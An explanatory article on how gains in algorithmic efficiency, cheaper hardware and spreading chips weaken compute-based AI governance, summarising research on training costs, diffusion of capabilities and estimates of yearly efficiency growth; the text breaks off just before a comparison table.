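# How Gains in Algorithmic Efficiency Weaken Compute-Based AI Governance

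## Why governments can act on AI through chips, and the argument that this will not last

Compute governance means using control over chips and computation, or information about them, to steer the development of AI. "Compute" refers both to the computation used to train or run an AI system and to the chips that supply it. Governments already do some of this. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives as examples US export controls on high-end AI chips and the European Union's AI Act, which imposes extra duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

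Governments can influence AI through chips because training the most capable models takes a great deal of hardware, and very few companies can make that hardware. Both facts could change. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, chips are getting cheaper, and more people in more countries own them. A common argument in the field is therefore that this influence is shrinking, so rules that depend on it will do the most good if governments adopt them early.

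### What it takes to train a frontier model

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of a very large number of adjustable values called weights. During training, a developer runs vast amounts of data through the network and adjusts the weights until the network performs well. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question, write code or generate an image. Researchers measure a model's training compute as the total number of FLOP used to train it. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition.

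That total has grown enormously. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, put the increase for notable AI systems at a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, or a doubling about every six months. The computation that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so the rest had to come from developers spending more and building bigger clusters of chips. They did so because it worked. Researchers have found "scaling laws": a model's performance on its training task improves predictably as developers add compute, data and model size. (Performance on any particular practical task is harder to predict.)

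Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor that the field uses as a standard unit for measuring compute. The training also used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost about $490 million. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need roughly 100 days to do that much work. The figures are rough because xAI's public statements are vague, but Epoch AI's estimate for an OpenAI training run is on a similar scale, at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Grok 4's training compute came to about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any training run known to Epoch AI when it compiled its figures in 2026.

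A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but it can then run on a cluster of only a few, according to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026). Across millions of users, inference does use more computation than training; Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon estimate that it made up 90% of the workload on the company's cloud. But one person running one copy needs very little. Copies are also easy to move, since the weights of the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, by Barnett's count, and fit on an ordinary hard drive.

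People who want to govern AI through chips concentrate on training. A government that waits until a model is in use has to find every copy, including stolen ones, and Sastry and colleagues doubt that any regulator could do so reliably. They add that one copy is enough to cause some harms, since a pathogen design made with a model can spread without the model.

### Four properties that make compute governable

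AI developers need compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is very concentrated.

Large clusters are hard to hide because they fill industrial buildings, draw as much power as a town and need heavy cooling equipment outside. Outsiders can also estimate their size. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* entry uses satellite images, company disclosures and a model that infers power from cooling equipment to estimate a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts and about 81,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power). According to *AI data centers*, Epoch AI's tracker covered 86 sites in September 2026, which held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. However, a state could put a data centre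 underground or inside a factory, and satellite images do not show which programs a data centre is running.

Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop other people from using it. A cloud company, for example, can cut off a customer. Chips are also rivalrous, because two customers cannot use the same hour of the same chip. Ideas are neither excludable nor rivalrous. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Sastry and colleagues use the episode to show the difficulties a government would face if it tried to govern AI by controlling algorithms.

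As for quantifiability, anyone who knows a run's training compute can work out roughly what it cost, with a formula that Epoch AI uses:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the developer achieves in practice, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. An H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. A regulator can reverse the calculation to work out how large a model a given cluster could train in a given time, but nobody can make a comparable calculation for a research team's talent.

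Finally, a government that wants to count new chips, or to withhold them, has only a few companies to deal with. In 2024, TSMC of Taiwan made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It used extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

### What governments do with these properties

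Sastry and colleagues sort the possible uses into visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who is training which AI systems. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above a set size, and owners of very large clusters to report their locations. Most developers rent chips from cloud companies, so a rule requiring those companies to identify their largest customers, much as banks must, would expose a big training run without a physical inspection.

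Allocation means deciding who gets chips. Governments can subsidise access, as the US and UK did by setting up public computing programmes for academic researchers. They can also deny it, as the US did in October 2022 when it prohibited the sale of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations, along with much of the equipment for making them.

Enforcement means stopping or punishing violations of a rule, and most ideas for doing this through chips are still proposals. Manufacturers could limit how many chips can connect to each other at full speed, which would prevent anyone from assembling a giant cluster without affecting small users. A chip could carry a digital licence that a regulator has to renew. A large run could require cryptographic approval from several parties before it starts, as some nuclear weapons require more than one person to unlock them. Sastry and colleagues call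 these mechanisms highly speculative and warn that they could also be used for surveillance or concentrate power in whoever controls them.

All three uses give a government leverage, which here means the extent to which it can change who trains which AI systems by acting on compute. Leverage comes in degrees. A government might be able to stop a start-up, but not a rival state, from training a frontier model, or it might see every large training run at home and none abroad. Having leverage also doesn't mean that a government will use it well.

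### The conditions, and the trends against them

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute governance is most effective when reaching a given level of capability takes a lot of compute, each unit of compute is expensive, and using a lot of it requires a large data centre. The first two conditions keep the number of possible developers small. The third makes those developers visible, because large data centres are rarer, more expensive and easier to spot than small ones.

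The same paper identifies, for each condition, a trend that is slowly weakening it. Improvements in algorithmic efficiency reduce the FLOP developers need to reach a given capability. Hardware price-performance, the computation available per dollar of hardware, is also improving. And researchers are working on ways to split one training run across several smaller data centres, which would make the giant site unnecessary. According to the paper, training to a fixed level of capability therefore becomes "somewhat less governable" every year.

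Efficiency gains do not weaken the four properties equally. Heim and colleagues expect compute to become less detectable and less excludable as a given capability requires less power and money. Regulators will still be able to count chips and FLOP, but a FLOP count will be a less useful guide to capability because the same amount of compute will train a more capable model each year.

### The argument in six premises

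Versions of the argument have circulated since at least 2023. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an international body that would restrict large training runs, already described control of compute as effective in the short term, until algorithmic gains forced adjustments. By 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) could call algorithmic progress the "most widely discussed structural threat" to the whole approach. Put in full, the argument runs:

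1. A government's leverage depends on three conditions: dangerous capabilities take a lot of compute, compute is expensive, and using a lot of it requires a large data centre.
2. Algorithmic efficiency keeps improving, so the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling.
3. The improvements reach developers who are outside the government's control.
4. Chips, and the ability to make them, spread to more owners and more countries.
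5. The danger begins at some fixed level of capability, whether or not a model at that level is still among the most advanced.
6. Leverage, once lost, is hard to regain.

A government that waits for better evidence before acting therefore loses leverage in the meantime, so waiting makes sense only if the evidence is worth more than the lost leverage.

A worked example in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) shows how premise 2 would affect a monitoring scheme. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors who monitored only clusters of at least 10,000 chips would then miss it, so they would have to either keep lowering the threshold or start by monitoring many more clusters than they need to.

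Premise 3 is a separate claim, because a method that never leaves one company's servers makes nobody else more efficient. Methods spread when companies publish papers and when researchers change employers. Developers can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. If a company publishes a model's weights, others can fine-tune that model instead of training their own from scratch. Fine-tuning typically takes under 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

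Given premise 4, the absolute number of chips that governments can't see matters more than the share. A January 2026 article in The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, reports the worldwide total. One per cent of that is 150,000 H100 equivalents, and a single cluster of that size could repeat the Grok 4 run in about ten weeks. Barnett makes the general point that governments could keep track of most of the world's chips and still miss enough for a large secret run.

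Premise 5 depends on which kind of danger concerns a government. A model that can guide an amateur through building a biological weapon does not become safer when a better model comes out. A military advantage, however, depends on being ahead of a rival. Sastry and colleagues call this the question of absolute versus relative capabilities, and they think it largely determines how much efficiency gains undermine compute governance. The compute needed to match GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, keeps falling, while the compute needed to build the best model of the day keeps rising. Barnett firmly takes the absolute view. He counts as "catastrophically dangerous" any model that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build one that could, or be modified to do either, and he wants governments to remain able to prevent anyone from training such a model.

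For premise 6, Barnett grades fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how hard each would be to reverse. He rates continued algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model "almost impossible" to reverse. A discovery cannot be withdrawn once it is published. He rates losing track of existing chips or of new chip production as difficult to reverse, and he thinks states' refusal to accept inspections and the political influence of AI companies are reversible.

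He also concludes that governments should act before the evidence is clear, which goes further than the six premises do on their own. He argues that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until it has been trained. Governments may therefore learn where the point of no return was only after they have passed it. Someone could accept all six premises and still disagree, because early rules have drawbacks too. If a year of waiting would teach governments a lot and lose them little, waiting could be the right choice.

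Few people dispute that algorithms are becoming more efficient, though estimates of the speed vary widely. Premises 3 and 5 are the most contested. If the largest efficiency gains appear only when a developer has an enormous cluster, small developers get little from them. And if the worst dangers come from the most capable models, the relevant compute is the amount those models need, and Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

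## How falling compute requirements reduce control: two opposite effects

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) explains how the same technical progress can spread existing capabilities to more people and also help the richest developers stay ahead.

### From dollars to performance

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image classifiers. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Language models have become cheaper to train too. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing to train in 2020, and two years later a company called Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price.

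Pilz and colleagues break the cost of training into two steps. A developer first turns dollars into computation, at a rate set by hardware price-performance. The developer then turns computation into performance, meaning a measurable score such as classification accuracy, at a rate set by algorithmic efficiency. In a longer version of the paper from 2023, Pilz and colleagues write this as:

b = f_h(i)

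p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the investment in dollars, b is the number of operations it buys, and p is the performance of the finished model. The function f_h stands for the hardware and f_a for the algorithms. Together they make up compute efficiency, the performance a developer gets per dollar spent on training.

Gains in hardware and algorithms multiply, as the ImageNet figures show. According to studies that Pilz and colleagues cite, the price-performance of graphics processors for machine learning doubled about every two years, so it rose fourfold in four years. The compute needed for 93% accuracy halved every nine months, falling by a factor of about 40 over the same period. Together, these gains should have cut the cost of a $1,000 training run by a factor of about 160, to about $6, which is close to the actual $5.

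A rise in compute efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that last year's performance now costs less, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that someone who spends as much as last year gets a better model. Both terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which used them for methods that learn from less data.

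To show how the two effects combine, Pilz and colleagues imagine a company that spends heavily to lead the field, a smaller company that trains models without trying to lead, and an individual with very little money. Each one's budget stays the same from year to year. All three benefit equally from new methods, and none uses another's models. A dangerous capability, X, appears once a model's performance passes a certain level.

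The developer that spends the most is the first to reach a dangerous capability, X. As efficiency improves, a smaller company can train a model with X, and eventually an individual can too. But the top spender also keeps improving during this time. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, by Heim and Pilz, presents a version in which the top spender has already reached an even more dangerous capability, Y, by the time the smaller company reaches X.

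### A fixed capability and the frontier

How much leverage a government loses therefore depends on whether it is worried about absolute or relative capabilities. It needs leverage over a fixed capability if it wants to keep that capability from some people, and over the frontier if it wants to decide who trains the most capable models of the day and under what conditions.

Suppose that a leading company trains its models with 10²⁶ FLOP and a small company can use only 10²⁴. Suppose also that methods become ten times more efficient every year and both companies get the full benefit. After two years, the small company can build a model as capable as the one the leader had at the start. A government policy that relied on the small company's lack of chips to prevent this would have failed.

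The leader's 10²⁶ FLOP, however, now do the work of 10²⁸ FLOP with the old methods. The leader still has a hundred times as much effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over an older method). In general, if the leader uses L FLOP, the follower uses F, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the ratio between them after t years is:

(L × g^t) ÷ (F × g^t) = L ÷ F

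Because both companies benefit equally from the efficiency gain, the small company would still need a hundred times its current hardware to match the leader. A government that requires safety tests for the largest training runs would still test the most capable models, and one that withholds chips from a rival would still keep that rival from building them. Governments can lose this control over frontier models for other reasons, such as if enough chips for a frontier run become easy to get, but shared efficiency gains alone don't remove it.

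### How long leverage over a fixed capability lasts

If a capability needs C₀ FLOP today, then after t years it needs:

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

The time it takes the compute requirement to fall to a lower amount, C, is therefore ln(C₀ / C) ÷ ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now, we can use this formula to estimate when the requirement will fall below 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in the EU's AI Act, or when someone with a very small cluster could train a model with it.

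A useful size for the small cluster is 16 H100s. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a treaty that would ban larger clusters outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running for a year at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or one five-hundredth of 10²⁶.

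Estimates of g for language models run from about 3 a year, the usual figure for 2012 to 2023, up to the 16 to 60 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), while Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for ten or more. The results for 3, 10 and 60 are:

| Yearly efficiency factor (g) | Time until the capability needs less than 10²⁵ FLOP | Time until 16 H100s could train it in a year |
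|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 2.7 years |
| 60 | 0.56 years | 1.5 years |

The times in the last column don't include the year of training. The results depend much more on g than on the starting point. If the capability needs 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the assumed amount, the wait until the small cluster can train it grows by only 2.1 years at g = 3. If g is 60 instead of 3, the wait shrinks by more than four years.

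These figures are illustrative and rest on three assumptions. The first is that g stays constant, although progress could slow as the easy improvements run out or speed up if AI systems do more of the research. The second is that gains are the same at every scale. If the best methods only help developers with huge clusters, the owner of 16 H100s will wait longer than the table suggests. The third is that nobody copies from stronger models, and copying would shorten the wait.

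### What denying compute achieves

The same formula shows how much time a government gains by restricting an actor's access to chips. An actor with B FLOP reaches the capability when C₀ / g^t has fallen to B, which takes ln(C₀ / B) ÷ ln g years. If a government cuts the actor's compute by a factor of k, the actor has only B / k FLOP, and the time becomes ln(k × C₀ / B) ÷ ln g. Subtracting one from the other gives:

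delay = ln k ÷ ln g

In addition to the three assumptions above, this assumes that the actor benefits fully from the efficiency gains and that the capability was initially out of its reach. The delay does not depend on B or C₀, so it is the same for a capability slightly out of reach as for one far out of reach.

If compute requirements fall threefold each year (g = 3), halving an actor's compute delays it by about seven and a half months, and cutting its compute a hundredfold delays it by 4.2 years. At g = 60, the delays are two months and 1.1 years. Long delays are almost impossible to achieve this way, because each extra year of delay multiplies the required cut by g. To delay an actor by ten years, a government would have to cut its compute by a factor of about 59,000 at g = 3, or ten billion at g = 10.

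An actor also recovers from a cut sooner if its remaining chips improve. If the computation available to it grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, as better hardware might allow, then the effective value of g rises from 3 to 4.2, and a tenfold cut delays the actor by 1.6 years instead of 2.1.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a more general argument. For a capability that matters once a model passes some threshold, it describes compute controls as "a delay rather than a permanent ceiling". A restricted actor that gets only part of the efficiency gains has to wait longer, but it still reaches the threshold provided that its efficiency keeps improving exponentially.

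At the frontier, an actor with a hundredth of the leader's compute reaches each new capability 4.2 years after the leader at g = 3, and it is still 4.2 years behind a decade later. If the leader also spends more each year, the actor falls further behind. A permanent four-year lag might satisfy a government that fears a rival's military advantage, but a government that wants nobody to have a certain capability gets four years to take other measures.

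### Whether a lasting lead is worth anything

Having a hundred times as much compute is useful only if the extra compute improves performance in a way that matters. Pilz and colleagues point out that programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which more compute could improve them only slightly. Where performance has a ceiling like this, the leading developer stops improving and the others catch up.

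Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, think that something similar will happen to AI in general. Their argument starts from a scaling law for loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is training compute, and 1.7 is the floor that no amount of compute can push loss below. Gundlach and colleagues compare a "meek" developer, who spends $1,000 on every model, with a leader who starts at $1,000 and multiplies spending by 3.57 each year. Both benefit from hardware that improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms that improve by a factor of 2.8. With these numbers, the leader's advantage in loss grows for a little over three years and then shrinks, because the leader is getting close to the floor while the meek developer still has more room to improve. Under an older scaling law, the advantage peaks after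 about ten years.

They conclude that there may be a temporary "governance window" in which a few large organisations are far ahead and regulators can concentrate on them. Their evidence that the window is closing is mixed. Among models that cost users between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens (word fragments), the best were quickly catching up with the best models at any price. For training compute, which is what matters for compute governance, they had to use model size as a rough substitute. By that measure the gap looked constant or even growing, and they call the data inconclusive.

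Measuring the gap in units of loss is also a problem, because the ratio and the difference between two developers' losses can suggest different trends. By their formula, if the leader has 500 times as much compute as the follower, the follower's avoidable loss (the part above the floor) is about 2.6 times the leader's, however efficient everyone becomes. But the difference between the two losses halves about every four years at g = 3, because both are shrinking, which makes the leader's advantage seem to be disappearing. A government can't tell from either measure whether the leader's model can do something dangerous that the follower's can't.

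Fogelson and colleagues, three of whom wrote the "meek models" paper, prove that if a measure has an upper limit, as a percentage score does, the gap always closes eventually, even when the leader's compute grows exponentially faster. If the measure has no upper limit, then for well-behaved functions the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. That function is nearly flat, rising by only about 0.7 between 10²⁶ and 10⁵² FLOP. So on most unlimited measures that respond noticeably to compute, the leader stays ahead.

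Chess has measures of both kinds. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so more compute no longer helps anyone who just wants to beat humans. But more compute can still give one chess program an advantage over another.

For some dangerous capabilities, most of the harm becomes possible once a model can do the task reliably, and a better model adds little. Fogelson and colleagues give the examples of reproducing a known software vulnerability and guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. Other dangers keep growing with capability, such as how many targets an attacker can hit, or depend on the opponent, such as how well an attack adapts to an active defence. For these, a lead in compute may stay valuable indefinitely. Even where the gap eventually closes, it usually widens first, and closing it may take a long time.

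### The evidence from benchmarks

No study has directly measured both effects on dangerous capabilities. The closest study measures performance on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of broad knowledge and reasoning. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses the training compute and scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how much of each model's performance came from compute and how much from better methods.

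For the best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance. But the compute needed to reach a fixed and fairly low score (15%, after correcting for lucky guesses) fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Matching an old level of performance therefore took far less compute, while the top scores still went to developers with enormous amounts of it, as Pilz and colleagues' account would predict.

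The figures for the frontier are less certain than they look because companies such as OpenAI don't publish their training compute. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest run on Epoch's list. When they left out the doubtful estimates, compute was still the main driver of progress at the frontier. They also excluded reasoning models, which do much of their work during inference, so the result may not apply to newer systems.

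The 50-fold and 8,000-fold falls are also imperfect measurements of g. Methods shared across the field accounted for a factor of only 7.5, and much of the rest came from techniques specific to one company or one model. Mertens and colleagues count the use of "teacher models" among the company techniques, so some of the apparent efficiency may come from copying stronger models, which the formulas above leave out.

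### Whether the largest investors meet new dangers first

If performance depends mostly on compute, the companies that spend the most on it should be the first to develop any new capability, including dangerous ones. Pilz and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which was probably the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and which showed abilities in mathematics and coding that nobody had seen in earlier models. One example is weak evidence, but benchmark results for general-purpose models also support this.

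A smaller developer could still reach a given capability first by using a better method. Mertens and colleagues found that, among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times more efficient than others. That advantage would let a developer overtake a rival with ten times its compute, but not one with 500 times. They found little sign of such large differences in efficiency at the frontier.

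Specialised models are a clearer exception. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. A single H100 at 40% utilisation could do that much computation in three days. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could be crucial to developing biological weapons. Rules based on training compute would not cover them. Even the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, which is far stricter than any existing law, would let anyone train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without approval.

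The first company to train a dangerous model may not be the first to notice the danger. Pilz and colleagues caution that developers may overlook some capabilities unless they test rigorously, and that some may be discovered only after release, when malicious users also have access.

The paper separately discusses several factors that its simple account leaves out. Leaders have increased their spending over time, from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 to a reported figure of up to $100 million for GPT-4. They also keep more of their methods secret. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Higher spending and greater secrecy both make it more likely that leaders will reach dangerous new capabilities first. But if a leader publishes a model's weights or a spy steals them, other people get the capability immediately, without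 training anything.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments should supervise the largest developers closely, because most new dangers will probably appear there, and should also prepare for those dangers to become widely available. They call the time between a capability's discovery and its spread to malicious or irresponsible actors the "critical period". If the first such actor has a hundredth of the leader's compute, the delay formula gives a rough estimate of 4.2 years at g = 3 and 1.1 years at g = 60. The period is shorter if the actor can copy the leader.

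In that time, governments could require leading developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and share the results. The developers could also use their better models for defence, for example by finding and fixing software vulnerabilities before attackers with weaker models find them. Heim and Pilz add that governments may sometimes want to "buy time" by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute.

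Defence will not always work. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. Governments can try to control what an attacker physically needs by screening orders for synthetic DNA or restricting laboratory equipment. If that isn't enough, Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to stop people from developing such models, and want them to prepare ways of doing so in advance.

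An agreement among leading developers to pause would not be enough on its own. In the longer version of their paper, Pilz and colleagues explain that the access effect would continue during the pause, so more and more actors could build the models that the leaders had agreed not to build. A long pause would therefore need global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and they doubt that even this would give full control.

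To deal with this, Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on AI algorithms as well as chips, which would lower g. If a ban on research cut the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.1, it would take 65 years instead of 5.7 before 16 H100s could train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. But governments would then have to control ideas, which are much harder to control than chips.

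## How fast algorithmic efficiency improves

How long a government has before a capability spreads depends mostly on g, the factor by which the compute needed for that capability falls each year. To estimate g, researchers need to know the training compute, capability, and release date of many models. Release dates are easy to find, but companies often keep training compute secret. The best models also approach full marks on most recent benchmarks within a year or two, so no single test covers a long period.

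Researchers estimate the rate of improvement from such data in two main ways. They can fit an equation relating compute, time and capability across all the models, or they can choose a fixed score and track over time the least compute any developer has used to reach it.

### Fitting an equation to many models

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI. They collected data on language models from 2012 to 2023, including each model's size, its amount of training data and its loss. They then fitted a scaling law that also allows for progress over time:

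loss = E + A / (N × q_N)^α + B / (D × q_D)^β

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and E is the lowest possible loss. q_N and q_D stand for how much use a developer gets out of each weight and each piece of data, and Ho's team assumed that both grow exponentially over time. If q_D doubles, a developer can reach the same loss with half the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the yearly saving in compute is the growth in q_N multiplied by the growth in q_D. This saving came to a factor of about 3, so the necessary compute halved roughly every eight months.

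That figure describes an earlier period and covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It is also less certain than people who quote it tend to assume. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put the rate at roughly 2 to 6, but Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI gives a much wider 95% interval of 1.5 to 64, which he recalculated with updated data.

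Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a measure of capability that combines 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models, and most models had taken only some of the tests. They assumed that a single number, C_m, describes each model's capability, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D_b, on the same scale:

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

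Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%, and α_b sets how steeply it rises for a given benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. A computer then searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the scores. On the resulting scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

To separate compute from better methods, Ho and colleagues used a second equation:

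C_m = k × ln F + b

F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within a family that shares the same methods and data. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama with four models each, and k averaged 0.168. Given k, b can be calculated for every other model. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

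Most of the uncertainty comes from k. A small k means that compute adds little capability, so better methods have to account for more of the progress. Estimating k from the original Llama models alone gives a yearly factor of 5, while Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Together, the three families' intervals run from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues also got a factor of 9 when they followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones. Estimating k from all models at once gave 2.7 or 3.5, depending on which of these frontiers they followed, and fitting k and a time trend together by ordinary least squares gave 20.

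Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, started from a different measure of capability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes each model's "time horizon": the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 time horizons doubled about every seven months. Using Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Whitfill and colleagues estimated that a model's time horizon grows as its training compute to the power of 0.454. They could then subtract the part of the trend that compute explains:

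growth from better methods = (growth in time horizon ÷ 0.454) − growth in compute

All three are logarithmic growth rates. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year, which requires about 14 times as much effective compute. Developers increased their actual compute roughly fourfold, which leaves an estimated factor of 3.5 for better methods, with a 95% interval of 2 to 37.

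This method depends heavily on the time-horizon trend, which may have sped up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the doubling time as four to seven months. With a four-month doubling time and everything else the same, the formula yields about 25 instead of 3.5. The figure of 25 isn't a reliable estimate, since newer models may also gain more or less from extra compute than the two families did.

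More recently, Mertens and colleagues used an equation with terms for compute, release period and developer. They estimated that shared methods improved efficiency 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. When they repeated the analysis with a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, the shared gain was 11-fold, or about 4.4-fold a year.

### Tracing the least compute for a fixed score

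A mathematically simpler way to estimate the rate of improvement is to compare the training compute of two models. Alibaba used about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Qwen2.5-72B. Seven and a half months later, it released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was more capable and took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, an eleventh as much. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 46 in a year.

MIRI used this pair as a check on a larger analysis of models from 2023 to 2025. The analysis combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the company Artificial Analysis's index, which averages ten benchmarks. For index scores of 5, 10, 15 and so on, MIRI picked out every model that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model had, then fitted a line through those models on a logarithmic scale. The slope of each line is the yearly rate for that score.

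The median of these rates was 16. An average of the slopes, weighted by the analyst's judgement, came to 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of nearly 60. The difference is largely due to the fitted rate for models that reached a score of 45 on the index, which was about 30,000 a year. Leaving that score out and keeping the other weights lowers the average to about 25. MIRI's overall guess for the following year, which also draws on earlier research, was 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

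Absurd rates like 30,000 appear because each line passes through only a few models, and the first model to reach a score may have used far more compute than it needed. Ho and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI released Grok 4. GPT-5 performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Treating that fivefold difference as one month of progress gives a yearly rate of 5¹², or more than 200 million. The field's methods did not improve that fast; the two companies had made different choices about how much compute to use.

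Ho and colleagues also applied the tracing method to their own data as a check. Their results for ten bands of capability ranged from 2 to 400 a year, with a median of 10, and they consider these results less reliable than their main estimate.

The two methods can give different rates even for the same models. The equation that Mertens and colleagues fitted implies that efficiency improved by a factor of 3.5 a year. The least compute that reached their fixed score of 15% fell faster, dropping 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold among all developers. Averaged over the 26 months from January 2023 to the end of their data, those drops equal factors of about 6 and 60 a year. The equation estimates what an average developer gained from shared methods, while the least-compute figure tracks whichever developer reached the score with the least compute at each point.

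### Evidence from prices and from companies

*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch, Mertens and Thompson, infers algorithmic progress from the prices users pay. For frontier models, the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, partly because chips became cheaper and companies competed. After restricting the data to open models and dividing by the fall in hardware prices, the paper estimates that algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of about 3 a year.

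This figure measures the cost of running a model, which can fall without the cost of training falling, so its apparent agreement with the 2024 estimate does not confirm that estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical essay, attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation from ever better large models. MIRI's analysis treats the slower fall in prices as slight evidence against its own high figures.

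Companies know their own training compute, so their staff could estimate efficiency gains better than outsiders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, guessed in 2025 that better methods were raising efficiency about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that he may be counting some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and its utilisation drops from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to run. Its engineers then restore utilisation to 60%. If the company counts this as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency and also counts the new chips as growth in compute, it has counted part of the same improvement twice. Amodei has a great deal of experience training language models, and the essay's author acknowledges having none, but Amodei published no calculation that would show whether he double-counted.

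The estimates compare as follows:

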